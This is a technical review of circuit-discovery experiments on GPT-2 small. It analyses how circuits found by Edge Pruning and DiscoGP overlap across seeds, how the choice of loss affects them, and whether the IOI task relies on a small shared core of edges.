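| Docstring | cross-entropy | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749.0 | 99.75% |

With cross-entropy, the circuits became smaller, more accurate and less alike. Chen and colleagues think the KL loss makes a mask keep edges that preserve the model's whole output, rather than edges that perform the task. They conclude that matching the full distribution produces a "seeming algorithmic stability", and that Edge Pruning also finds many different circuits when the loss is specific to the task.

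### Why the full distribution constrains a mask more

GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). If $p(y)$ is the full model's probability for token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the circuit's, the KL divergence is

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The slope of this sum with respect to the circuit's logit for $y$ (the raw score before conversion to a probability) is $q(y)-p(y)$, so any token for which $q(y)$ and $p(y)$ differ affects how the mask is updated.

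The cross-entropy loss for IOI depends only on the difference $\Delta$ between the logits of the two names, here Mary and John. It is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right),$$

and the other 50,255 tokens have no effect on it. In this invented example, two circuits try to reproduce the same prediction:

| | Mary | John | the | All other words | Cross-entropy on the two names | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
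| Full model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.006 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.028 | 0.59 |

Circuit 2 moves most of the probability to other words but keeps Mary 35 times as likely as John, as in the full model. It therefore has a lower cross-entropy loss than circuit 1, but a much higher KL.

The same applies to single edges. If two edges raise Mary over John by the same amount, they are interchangeable under cross-entropy, whatever they do to the rest of the vocabulary. The starting values and the noise then determine which one stays in the circuit, as in the earlier two-edge example. Under KL, the two edges are interchangeable only if they also have the same effect on the other likely tokens. This rules out many pairs but not exact duplicates, which may be one reason the KL circuits don't overlap completely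 either.

The constraint is weaker than it would be if all 50,257 tokens mattered equally, because tokens to which both the model and the circuit assign very low probability add almost nothing to the KL divergence. Interchange ablation also makes the constraint easier to satisfy, because the removed edges still supply the sentence structure, which helps predict that a name or a word like "the" comes next.

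The corrupted prompt supplies the wrong names. If it is about Alice and Bob, a circuit could give "Alice" most of the probability and still get a good cross-entropy score, as long as it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". KL would penalise this heavily. So some of the extra edges under KL may be there to favour the names in the actual prompt over those in the corrupted one, which seems relevant to IOI. Checking which tokens the cross-entropy circuits rank first would show whether they favour the corrupted names.

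Changing the loss reduced the number of tokens and also changed which circuits score well. KL divergence rewards a circuit for matching the full model, so a circuit that is more confident in Mary than the model is gets a worse score. Cross-entropy keeps improving as the gap between the names grows, even far beyond the full model's gap. This difference probably contributes to the higher accuracy of the cross-entropy circuits.

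Such overshooting occurred in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. The paper scored circuits by how much of the model's preference between two continuations they recovered, and one circuit scored 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match.

Once the gap $\Delta$ is large, increasing it further barely lowers the cross-entropy. The slope has magnitude $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The sparsity penalty can then remove edges with little increase in the task loss, and small random differences may decide which ones go first. Part of the drop in overlap could therefore come from maximising the gap instead of matching the full model's, rather than from ignoring the other tokens. Training a mask to match the full model's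 probabilities for just the two names would separate the two effects.

In the 2024 seed experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues computed all their metrics for Greater-Than over only the 100 two-digit endings from 00 to 99, whereas they used the whole vocabulary for the other tasks. The IoUs on Greater-Than were still generally between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper doesn't make clear whether the training loss had the same restriction. If it did, matching 100 probabilities was enough for that level of agreement.

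### How large the difference is

The drop from 0.340 to 0.064 on IOI probably overstates the effect of the loss, because both figures are minimums. Each depends on a single pair of circuits, and adding runs can lower it but never raise it. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 0.5 to 0.7 that Bhaskar and colleagues found, because that range describes most of their 66 pairs rather than the worst one.

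Chen and colleagues don't state the number of seeds, but their results rule out very small numbers. With two circuits, the lowest IoU would simply be the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. For the IOI circuits trained with KL, this is 226/787, or 0.29, instead of the reported 0.340. Three circuits can't have an average of 498.5 edges. There must have been at least four runs, and four fits every row of the table. (The demonstration files that Chen and colleagues released with their code contain only two circuits for each loss, so they give a single IoU per loss.)

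If there were four runs, one can estimate the average overlap from the published totals. The four cross-entropy circuits for IOI contain about 1,279 edges between them, counting an edge again each time it appears. These are spread over 644 different edges, 35 of which are in all four circuits. However one distributes the rest, an average pair must share at least 123 edges, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.24. Repeating the calculation for the other rows, and treating circuits trained with the same loss as equal in size, gives these ranges:

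| Task | Loss | Lowest IoU | Estimated average IoU with four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.340 | 0.46–0.56 |
| IOI | cross-entropy | 0.064 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Docstring | KL | 0.344 | 0.46–0.55 |
| Docstring | cross-entropy | 0.109 | 0.29–0.41 |

The loss still makes a difference on both tasks, but cross-entropy cuts the average overlap on IOI by roughly a quarter to a half rather than four fifths. The KL estimate for IOI is close to the 2024 range, so the rerun seems to have roughly reproduced the original result. The rerun's KL circuits had about 500 edges instead of the original 812, yet their overlap was no higher, which is weak evidence that the edges that varied in 2024 were not mostly filler.

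On IOI, the two least similar cross-entropy circuits have an IoU of 0.064 and share at least the 35 edges found in every circuit, so together they must contain at least 540 or so different edges. All the runs together used only 644, so the other runs added at most about 100 new edges and otherwise recombined edges from these two circuits. Four randomly chosen circuits of this size would have used about 1,260 different edges. Training with cross-entropy therefore kept selecting from the same 2% of the graph rather than producing an unrelated circuit each time.

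The circuits also differ in size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Cross-entropy circuits were 36% smaller than KL circuits on IOI and 49% smaller on Docstring. Smaller circuits overlap less by chance, but the effect is small here. The IoU expected by chance falls from 0.8% to 0.5% on IOI and from 5.6% to 2.8% on Docstring. These figures use the mean number of edges because the densities printed in the paper don't quite match it. Even the lowest cross-entropy IoU on IOI is about 13 times the chance level.

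The circuits could also have overlapped more despite their smaller size. A 320-edge circuit has room for all 226 edges that the KL circuits have in common, and two circuits of that size that both included those edges would have an IoU of at least 0.55.

Size could still matter indirectly. A larger circuit can keep both of two interchangeable edges, while a smaller one may keep only one, and which one it keeps can vary by seed. Comparing the two losses at the same number of edges could test this. In the code that Chen and colleagues released, Edge Pruning sets its final threshold to meet a chosen sparsity budget for either loss, so giving both losses the same budget should be easy. A careful test would also match the sparsity target used during training, since the trained masks may depend on it.

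### Whether the stability was only apparent

The cross-entropy runs do show that most of the 226 edges common to all the KL circuits aren't needed to rank the two names. Only 35 edges are in every cross-entropy circuit, so at least 191 of the 226 are missing from at least one of them, and those circuits averaged 98.65% accuracy. A researcher who saw only the KL circuits might have taken all 226 edges for the core of the IOI mechanism, which would be wrong for the narrow task of ranking Mary above John.

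The KL runs may have agreed because fewer circuits reproduce the model's whole prediction than rank the names correctly, and that would be a real fact about the model. A circuit that reproduces the full model's probabilities exactly also ranks the names as the model does, and Chen and colleagues kept only IOI prompts that the full model answers correctly. Every circuit with a perfect KL score therefore ranks the names perfectly, but many circuits that rank the names perfectly have a poor KL divergence, like circuit 2 in the example above. Since the ranking test accepts more circuits, we should expect training on it to give more varied results.

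Which result matters more depends on what a circuit is meant to explain. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as replicating what the model does, which it distinguishes from performing the task well. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) likewise argues that the ideal circuit is the one that replicates the model, not the one with the best task score. On this view, a circuit that outperforms the model describes behavior the model doesn't have. KL divergence is a natural measure of replication, and researchers still use it. For example, *MechRL* (2026) scores circuits in GPT-2 small by the fraction of a no-edge circuit's KL divergence that they eliminate.

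But testing whether a circuit replicates the model doesn't require the whole vocabulary. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* itself measures the share of the model's task score that a circuit recovers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares circuits for text and images, does much the same with the logit difference between two answers. These measures can consider as few tokens as cross-entropy does, but a circuit that matches the model scores 1, and a score above 1 counts as a departure from the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* also allows a measure based on the absolute or squared difference between the circuit's task score and the model's. None of these definitions equates faithfulness with the largest possible gap between the names, so the cross-entropy runs are a poor test of how much faithful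 circuits vary, even for someone who only wants to explain the choice between two names.

The Docstring results are a reason not to rely on KL alone. The KL circuits kept almost twice as many edges as the cross-entropy circuits but got the parameter name wrong on nearly 12% of prompts, compared with 0.25%. Docstring wasn't among the tasks in the 2024 paper, so the settings may have suited it badly. Even so, training on KL, which is computed over the whole vocabulary, can evidently produce a circuit that often gets the behaviour under study wrong.

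Chen and colleagues report accuracy as the only measure of output quality for these runs. *Circuit Compositions* reports both a circuit's accuracy and how far its output distribution diverges from the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1 so that tasks can be compared. Similar divergence figures for the Edge Pruning circuits would show how much of the model's prediction the cross-entropy circuits lose. If they lost very little, the case that many equally faithful circuits exist would be much stronger, since these circuits would pass a stricter test despite differing in most of their edges.

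## DiscoGP: twenty runs per task, and runs pushed apart on purpose

Two DiscoGP circuits for IOI from different seeds have an IoU of 18.5%, far below the 50% to 70% of most Edge Pruning pairs in the 2024 experiment. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP 20 times on each of nine tasks. They also added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit, which lowered the IoU of one IOI pair to 4.1%. They conclude that several circuits in the same model can each support a task independently. The circuits perform the task when everything else is set to zero, but it is much less clear that they work independently in the intact model, because the model fails when one circuit is removed, even though over 90% of the other's edges remain.

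### The objective

The three parts of DiscoGP's loss cover fidelity, completeness and sparsity. For a prompt $x_i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the full model's answer and let $p_m$ be the probabilities that the model gives with mask $m$ applied. The fidelity loss is

$$L_{\text{fidelity}}=-\sum_i \log p_m(\hat y_i\mid x_i).$$

A prompt adds 0.11 to this loss if the circuit gives the model's answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. Like the cross-entropy loss in the Edge Pruning rerun, this loss keeps falling as the circuit's confidence rises past the model's.

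The completeness loss applies to the complement, whose mask is $\tilde m=1-m$. With $K$ possible answers $y_1,\dots,y_K$, it is

$$L_{\text{complete}}=-\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\log p_{\tilde m}(y_k\mid x_i).$$

For two names, this has a minimum of 0.69 per prompt, reached when the complement gives each name a probability of 0.5. It rises to 1.20 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, whichever name is correct. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the DiscoGP preprint, explains that the circuit should include as many task-specific edges as possible.

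The sparsity loss is the expected edge density, written here with $l_e$ for the logit of edge $e$ and $|E|$ for the number of edges in the graph:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\sigma(l_e).$$

### A surcharge on used edges

Suppose that one run has returned a circuit $R$. Chen and colleagues give the next run an additional loss,

$$L_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

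and train on

$$L=L_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_sL_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_cL_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_oL_{\text{overlap}}(R).$$

The method is called Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion. The new term is the sparsity loss restricted to the edges in $R$, so edges in $R$ have a penalty weight of $\lambda_s+\lambda_o$ and all other edges have a weight of $\lambda_s$. The run may still keep an edge in $R$ if that edge lowers the other losses enough.

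The earlier example with two interchangeable edges shows how much the result depends on $\lambda_o$. With random sampling, its average loss was $1-0.8(p_1+p_2)+2p_1p_2$, and training ended with one edge or the other. Suppose the first run kept edge 1, and the second run adds a penalty of 0.1 for it. The second run then ends with edge 2 from an even start of (0.5, 0.5), but still ends with edge 1 from (0.9, 0.1). A weak penalty therefore changes the result only when the starting values are close, whereas a penalty above 0.8 rules out edge 1 from any start. A very low overlap under a strong penalty would show that an alternative circuit exists, but not how often an ordinary run would find it.

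### What two circuits share

The nine tasks are IOI, Docstring and seven from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In the anaphor tasks, the model has to continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself", or choose between singular and plural pronouns. In the determiner–noun tasks, it has to continue "This woman sees these" with "eyes" rather than "eye". The row labelled BLiMP apparently pools the six grammar tests below it.

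| Task | IoU, different seeds only | IoU, repelled pair | Accuracy of the repelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 18.5% | 4.1% | 100%, 100% |
| BLiMP | 26.4% | 5.1% | 96.8%, 92.6% |
| Anaphor gender | 21.0% | 6.2% | 96.0%, 95.3% |
| Anaphor number | 21.1% | 5.3% | 98.0%, 91.3% |
| Determiner–noun | 22.8% | 5.8% | 100%, 96.2% |
| … with irregular nouns | 19.7% | 6.2% | 100%, 99.0% |
| … with an adjective | 23.5% | 7.5% | 98.5%, 97.0% |
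| … with both | 25.9% | 6.4% | 100%, 99.0% |
| Docstring | 21.3% | 11.0% | 98.9%, 100% |

Chen and colleagues describe the overlap of the repelled pairs as close to chance, and write in their online summary that the circuits share "almost no edges". This is roughly right for IOI. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, whereas random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Their IoU is about twice the 1.9% expected by chance. The excess of 50 edges is far too large to be luck, but it is small compared with the size of the circuits.

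On the other tasks, the overlap is clearly above chance. If the circuits in each pair were about as large as the task's average repelled circuit, the chance IoU would be between 0.6% and 1.6%, and the observed values would be roughly 4 to 10 times as high. Pairs that differ only in seed exceed chance by even more. On IOI, the first two runs kept 897 and 971 edges and shared 292, compared with 27 expected by chance.

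Repulsion also seems to lower accuracy on the grammar tasks. The second circuit is less accurate than the first on all seven, with the largest gap, 6.7 percentage points, on anaphor number. It matches the first on IOI and is slightly more accurate on Docstring. So alternative circuits exist, but for grammar they may be slightly worse ones that a run finds only when the better edges are penalized more.

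The 4.1% overlap on IOI isn't typical, even for repelled runs. It comes from a pair that Chen and colleagues plot and describe as having the least overlap, and it is unclear how many pairs they chose from. Both circuits in that pair are larger than any in their list of 20 repelled IOI runs, so the pair probably came from runs outside the list, perhaps with a stronger overlap penalty. The first two circuits in the list share 213 edges and have an IoU of 12.9%. Across all nine tasks, the IoU of the first two circuits in each list is 12% to 18% for repelled runs and 16% to 24% for runs that differ only in seed.

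Comparing circuits for different tasks gives a stricter baseline than chance. In their 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP circuits for several of the same grammar tests. The IoU was 14.9% between anaphor gender and determiner–noun agreement, 18.3% between the two anaphor tasks, and 21.1% between determiner–noun agreement with regular and with irregular nouns. Circuits from two seeds on the same grammar task overlap only a little more, with IoUs of 19.7% to 26.4% in the table above and 15.6% to 23.5% for the first two runs in the lists.

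Many of the edges that two seeds share could therefore be ones that DiscoGP keeps for almost any grammar task. The comparison isn't exact, since the 2024 circuits seem to come from the version that prunes weights as well as edges. Those runs may also have shared a seed, which could have raised their overlap. Still, Yu and colleagues took the differences between 15% and 21% as a sign that similar tasks have similar circuits, but changing the seed produces differences just as large. Supporting their reading would require several seeds for every task.

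### Twenty runs on each task

For each task, Chen and colleagues divide the number of edges found in all 20 circuits by the number found in at least one. On IOI, this "mutual IoU" is 20/6,560 (0.30%) for runs that differ only in seed and 11/7,382 (0.15%) for runs with repulsion. On the other eight tasks, the seed-only runs all share between 17 and 50 edges, depending on the task, and the repelled runs all share between 9 and 37.

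Mutual IoU can only fall as runs are added, because a new circuit can remove edges from the intersection but never add any. Suppose a task had a single true circuit and each run missed a random 10% of its edges. Any two runs would have an IoU of about 82%, but only 12% of the edges would appear in all 20 runs. A mutual IoU of 0.30% therefore can't be compared with the pairwise figures in the previous table, and the decline by itself isn't very informative.

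The list of IOI runs allows better comparisons, since it gives the size of each circuit and the running totals for the intersection and the union. For the first three circuits these totals are enough to work out the average number of edges that a pair shares. The sizes add up to 2,835, the union has 2,183 edges and 128 edges are in all three, so the three pairs must share $2{,}835+128-2{,}183=780$ edges between them, or 260 each. The last column of this table shows what random circuits with 987 edges, the average size of the seed-only circuits, would give:

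| IOI | Different seeds only | With repulsion | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IoU, first three runs | 16% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Edges common to 5 runs | 64 | 41 | 0 |
| Edges common to 10 runs | 32 | 25 | 0 |
| Edges common to 20 runs | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Edges in any of 20 runs | 6,560 | 7,382 | about 15,000 |
| New edges in the last run | 82 of 805 | 141 of 824 | about 549 of 987 |

Together, the runs use less than half as many different edges as random circuits would, and later runs added fewer new ones. The second seed-only run added 679 edges that the first had not used, while the twentieth added only 82. The other 90% of its edges came from the roughly 20% of the graph that the previous 19 circuits had covered. Even in the last repelled run, 83% of the edges had already been found.

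DiscoGP isn't equally likely to keep every edge in this region either. If runs drew their edges evenly from some pool, an average overlap of 260 edges between two runs would imply a pool of about 3,400. Twenty runs could then not have used 6,560 different edges, and almost certainly no edge would have appeared in all twenty. So a few edges must appear in nearly every run, and thousands in only one or two.

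Chen and colleagues argue that neither noise from the initialisation nor instability in the search can explain the vanishing intersection. But noise would also make the intersection vanish, so the pairwise overlap is stronger evidence. At an IoU of 16%, two circuits share little more than a quarter of their edges. If there were only one circuit to find, the search would have to be extremely noisy to produce so little overlap, yet the circuits from runs that differed only in seed average 99.95% accuracy.

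But, as with Edge Pruning, much of the disagreement may concern surplus edges. These circuits keep about 3% of the graph, though about 1% was enough for almost perfect accuracy in the 2024 sweep, and Chen and colleagues say the extra edges may be noise. They also found that just three edges reach 86.7% accuracy on IOI, so even the 96 edges shared by their most dissimilar pair could easily contain a common mechanism. Repeating the 20 runs at 1% density would show how much of the disagreement comes from surplus edges.

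Repulsion has a modest and not quite uniform effect on the 20-run totals. For plain determiner–noun agreement, all runs share 17 edges with or without repulsion. With irregular nouns, the number of edges that appear in at least one run falls from 3,649 to 3,252, probably because the repulsion penalty makes circuits smaller as well as different. The average circuit for that task fell from 570 to 384 edges. On all nine tasks, the circuits trained with repulsion were smaller on average and slightly less accurate. Some of the decline in shared edges is therefore due to each circuit having fewer edges.

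### The same components, connected differently

The two circuits in the repelled IOI pair use 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes and have a node IoU of 64.2%. Random node sets of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 54%. Across the nine tasks, node overlap ranges from 49.0% to 93.0% and is 4 to 18 percentage points above chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, not in which components they contain.

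That is a narrower claim than saying the model has separate mechanisms for the same task. Two circuits could use the same MLP and attention head but connect them differently, one directly and the other through another MLP. Their edges would differ, but a researcher might describe what the head does in the same way for both.

The positions of the edges give some indication of how different the circuits are. In the IOI pair with the least overlap, the shared edges are mostly in the early layers, with very few in the middle and later ones. The two circuits also differ substantially in how many edges run into the middle-layer MLPs. The Docstring pair is less distinct because its circuits distribute their edges over the layers in much the same way, even though they share only 11% of them. This suggests that the two circuits do similar work at similar depths.

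Dead ends might account for part of the disagreement. An edge that leads to a component with no route to the output cannot affect the answer, but it still counts in the IoU. Chen and colleagues deleted everything that wasn't on a path from input to output when they built small circuits out of shared edges, but not when they measured overlap. DiscoGP has its own clean-up step, but it is unclear whether these runs used it. The edge-only IOI circuit in Yu and colleagues' 2024 preprint kept 2.97% of the edges and 19% of the nodes, compared with roughly 70% of nodes here. Leftover dead ends would produce such a gap, though the two papers may also count nodes differently. Removing the dead ends and recomputing the IoU would require no new training.

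### The worst seeds, and Pythia-160M

The results on IOI are more convincing than those on determiner–noun agreement with an adjective and irregular nouns, because every IOI run is good. The least accurate seed-only circuit on IOI scored 99.7%, and the least accurate repelled one scored 98.8%. On the agreement task, the worst runs scored 84% and 82%, respectively. Chen and colleagues count these circuits as faithful, but a circuit that gets nearly one answer in five wrong is a poor candidate for an equally valid explanation. One such run can also lower the overlap by removing edges from the intersection of all 20, and an average over the runs can hide it.

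Chen and colleagues repeated the 20 runs on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from the research group EleutherAI. Repulsion reduced the number of common edges on all nine tasks, including from 50 to 39 on IOI. The IOI circuits had about 2,300 edges, more than twice as many as in GPT-2, but averaged only 80% accuracy. Together the 20 seed-only circuits used 11,112 edges, while random ones would have used about 25,000, so the runs repeatedly selected edges from a limited part of the graph, as in GPT-2. The experiment shows that variation between runs isn't limited to GPT-2, but the circuits are too inaccurate to show that Pythia has many good ones for IOI.

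### Removing one circuit disables the other

The two circuits in the 4.1% pair, A and B, each score 100% on IOI with all other edges set to zero. Removing A from the full model takes out only 96 of B's 1,289 edges, leaving 93% of them, but the remaining model's accuracy is 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that B can't do the task by itself inside the model. Removing B instead leaves 92% of A's edges and gives an accuracy of 45.8%.

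The 96 shared edges may be indispensable to both circuits. If this is the pair that Chen and colleagues plotted, those edges are probably mostly in the early layers, where a fault would spread to everything downstream. Losing a few edges can be enough to cause a large drop in accuracy, since removing three particular edges from the full model lowers its accuracy to 31%. If this is the explanation, A and B are two versions of one mechanism, with a common part and many interchangeable ones, rather than independent circuits.

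Another possibility is that B works only when the rest of the model is silent. The model without A isn't B on its own, because it also contains about 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit. In an invented example, circuits A and B each add 1 to the score of the right name, and some other edges, W, subtract 1. The model answers correctly when the total is positive and guesses when it is zero:

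| What is switched on | Score for the right name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and W (the full model) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | right |
| A alone | 1 | right |
| B alone | 1 | right |
| B and W (A removed) | 1 − 1 = 0 | guess |
| A and W (B removed) | 1 − 1 = 0 | guess |

Here A and B share no edges, and both pass the tests for fidelity and completeness. But neither does the task independently in the full model, because it takes both to outweigh W. B succeeds alone only because the isolation test has removed W. Something like W exists in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that some attention heads lower the correct name's score on IOI.

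The training objective also contributes, because the completeness loss is lower when the model without A can't choose between the names. Training can reduce this loss by including edges in A whose removal disrupts B. A complement accuracy near 50% is therefore partly a result of DiscoGP's training objective, and is weaker evidence than it would be for a method without this loss.

Low complement accuracy is not hard to get even without such training. Yu and colleagues tested an IOI circuit from ACDC, which has no completeness loss. The circuit performs near chance by itself, yet removing it from the model left an accuracy of only 50.6%. The complement test can show that the removed edges mattered to the model, but not that they contain the whole mechanism or that no second mechanism was present.

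The complement may also have lost much more than the circuit for one task. On anaphor number, it scored exactly 41% in 16 of the 20 seed-only runs and 59% in another. One would expect these scores if the damaged model gave the same kind of answer to every prompt, such as always the plural pronoun, and was right whenever the test called for that answer.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from earlier reports of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when the main ones are removed, and others have described a similar "hydra effect", in which a later part of a model compensates for a missing one. Chen and colleagues say their circuits are different because they are "already present and active during standard model operation". But their tests don't measure standard operation. When B runs alone, its components receive only the signals that B's edges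 carry, and they may compute something that they never compute in the full model. Comparing the signals on B's edges when B runs alone with those in the full model would be a first step in checking this.

The complement results count against the idea that A and B are independent in the intact model, because an independent B should still have worked after A was removed. The experiments do establish that GPT-2 small contains many different sets of edges that can perform IOI once everything else is set to zero.

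Removing only the 1,062 edges of A that B doesn't use, which would leave B complete, could narrow down why the model fails without A. If accuracy returned to nearly 100%, the failure would come from losing the 96 shared edges, and both circuits would depend on them. If accuracy stayed near 46%, even a complete B would be unable to do the task alongside the model's remaining edges. Chen and colleagues already have both masks, so the test would require no further training.

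## Is there a core that every IOI circuit shares?

The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues made to differ still share 11 edges, which alone get over 90% of IOI prompts right. This suggests that every run finds the same small core and the seed only changes the edges around it. Chen and colleagues reject that view because they found ways to do without the core edges. But no search that had to avoid the core found a circuit that did well on the full IOI task, so the view holds up better for DiscoGP circuits than they suggest. The core probably doesn't work the way GPT-2 small does, though, since it runs through an attention head that normally lowers the score of the correct name.

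### From 20 circuits to three edges

Chen and colleagues intersected the edge sets of their circuits, dropped any edges that no longer lay on a path from the input to the output, and tested the remaining edges with everything else set to zero. The intersections kept working as they shrank, with accuracy still above 90% at 11 edges. The average repelled circuit has about 930 edges and scores 99.6%, so the other 920 or so edges add less than ten percentage points.

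A few more runs would probably not have removed these 11 edges from the intersection. It reached that size after 16 runs, and the last four runs removed nothing. If each run had independently kept each edge with 90% probability, the chance of all 11 surviving those four runs would have been only about 1%. DiscoGP must therefore keep these edges almost every time, even with a penalty for reusing edges. The completeness loss may be one reason, since it rewards a run for including edges that the rest of the model needs.

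Eleven edges have only 2,047 non-empty subsets, few enough to search exhaustively. The smallest subset that still performed well has three edges, which form a single path:

input embedding → MLP 0 → value channel of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, with both counted from 0. This path alone scores 86.7%.

The search covered only subsets of the 11 edges, so three-edge circuits may also exist elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 small has 90,786 paths from the input through exactly two components to the output, counting each head's three channels separately. Testing all of them would be feasible.

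### Head 10.7 in the hand-found circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an IOI circuit of 26 attention heads by hand, working backwards from the output. In the example about Mary and John, some of these heads detect that John appears twice. The S-Inhibition Heads use this information to steer attention away from John. The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

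The three main Name Movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and none of them is on the three-edge path. Head 10.7 does belong to the hand-found circuit, but as a Negative Name Mover Head. It attends to names as a Name Mover does, but lowers the score of the name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues replaced its direct signal to the output with one from a prompt about three unrelated names, the correct name's lead increased. They speculate that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

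A path through head 10.7 can still give the right answer, probably because, in the three-edge circuit, the head attends equally to every word. That circuit reaches the head only through its value channel, so the query and key channels, which determine where the head attends, receive zeros. John appears twice and Mary once, so John gets twice the attention and the head lowers his score twice as much as Mary's.

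The table shows this for the 11-token prompt "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to", assuming that the head lowers a name's score by the amount of attention it pays to that name. The full model's attention values are invented.

| | Attention to Mary | Attention to John | Change for Mary | Change for John | Name favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three edges alone | 1/11 | 2/11 | −0.09 | −0.18 | Mary |
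| Full model | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | John |

This explanation is an inference, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues supports it. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and passed it directly through the value and output weights of the negative heads. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens whose scores fell the most, compared with 12% for an average head. The route they tested matches the three-edge path, except that the residual stream also contains the embedding and the output of the first layer's heads.

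If the explanation is right, the core solves IOI prompts by counting names. It would fail when head 10.7 suppresses the correct name more than twice as strongly as the repeated one, which could explain part of its 13.3% error rate.

Wang and colleagues also wrote prompts that would test this. An extra sentence mentions Mary again before John gives something away, so both names appear twice. GPT-2 small still ranks Mary above John on about 77% of these prompts, while a circuit that counts names should be close to 50%. If the explanation is right, a similar path through head 11.10, the other Negative Name Mover, should do fairly well on ordinary IOI prompts. If it did, the three-edge core would not be unique even among circuits of its size.

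### Removing one, two or all three edges

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, keeping everything else in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Embedding → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7, and head 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
| Embedding → MLP 0, and head 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
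| Embedding → MLP 0, and MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude from the single removals that no edge is indispensable. This applies to the full model but not to the three-edge circuit, where removing any edge cuts the only path to the output. Even for the full model, it is weak evidence against a core, because a model with over 32,000 edges can usually make up for the loss of one. For example, MLP 0 still receives input from the 12 heads in its layer when its edge from the embedding is removed. The value channel of head 10.7 has 130 sources besides MLP 0, and the output has 156 besides head 10.7.

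The results for pairs are harder to explain, and Chen and colleagues don't say why removing two edges does so much more damage than removing one. The three edges lie in series, so if they mattered only as a path, cutting one would do as much harm as cutting all three. The accuracy is also well below the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged model ranks the wrong name higher on more than two thirds of the prompts, so it still distinguishes between the names to some extent.

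Removing the edge from MLP 0 to head 10.7 changes what the head computes, and the components above it may react, but the model still scores 99.9%. Also removing the head's edge to the output changes nothing in those components, because that edge leads only to the final sum. The sum just loses the head's own contribution. Leaving aside the final normalisation, that contribution must have made the difference between a right and a wrong answer on at least 68% of the prompts. Yet when the edge from MLP 0 is in place, the model still scores 99.8% without the head's contribution to the sum.

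Head 10.7 can switch to pushing towards the correct name, as Wang and colleagues saw when they knocked out the three main Name Movers. But removing these two edges doesn't affect the Name Movers, because no signal from head 10.7 reaches them, so they should still copy the correct name to the output.

The edges could therefore really interact, but the interaction would have to be strange, and an error in the evaluation seems at least as likely. Setting signals to zero could also have side effects. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and used average signals instead, because later components may depend on a signal's usual level. Repeating the pair removals with average signals, and recording the difference between the two names' scores as well as the accuracy, would show whether the effect is real. Until then, the pair results are weak evidence of which edges the model needs.

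### Searching without the core

Better evidence for a core comes from testing circuits without the three edges. When Chen and colleagues deleted these edges from the repelled IOI circuits, average accuracy dropped to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. This drop alone could just mean that the circuits are fragile, because DiscoGP trained the other edges with these three in place. So they also ran new searches that excluded the three edges from the start, so that training could produce a substitute. None of the resulting circuits exceeded 80% accuracy on IOI, even though the three edges alone reach 86.7%.

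The forbidden edges aren't equally restrictive, however. Blocking the edge from the embedding to MLP 0 degrades a component that feeds 408 other edges, and when Wang and colleagues knocked out MLPs one at a time, MLP 0 was the only one the model couldn't do without. The searches might have failed because of this edge alone. The single removals showed that the full model works without any one of the forbidden edges, but not whether a sparse circuit can. Forbidding one edge per search would show which of them a sparse circuit needs.

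Chen and colleagues then searched for circuits on ABBA prompts alone and on BABA prompts alone, again forbidding all three edges. This time they found circuits that worked well with fewer than 3.5% of the edges. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

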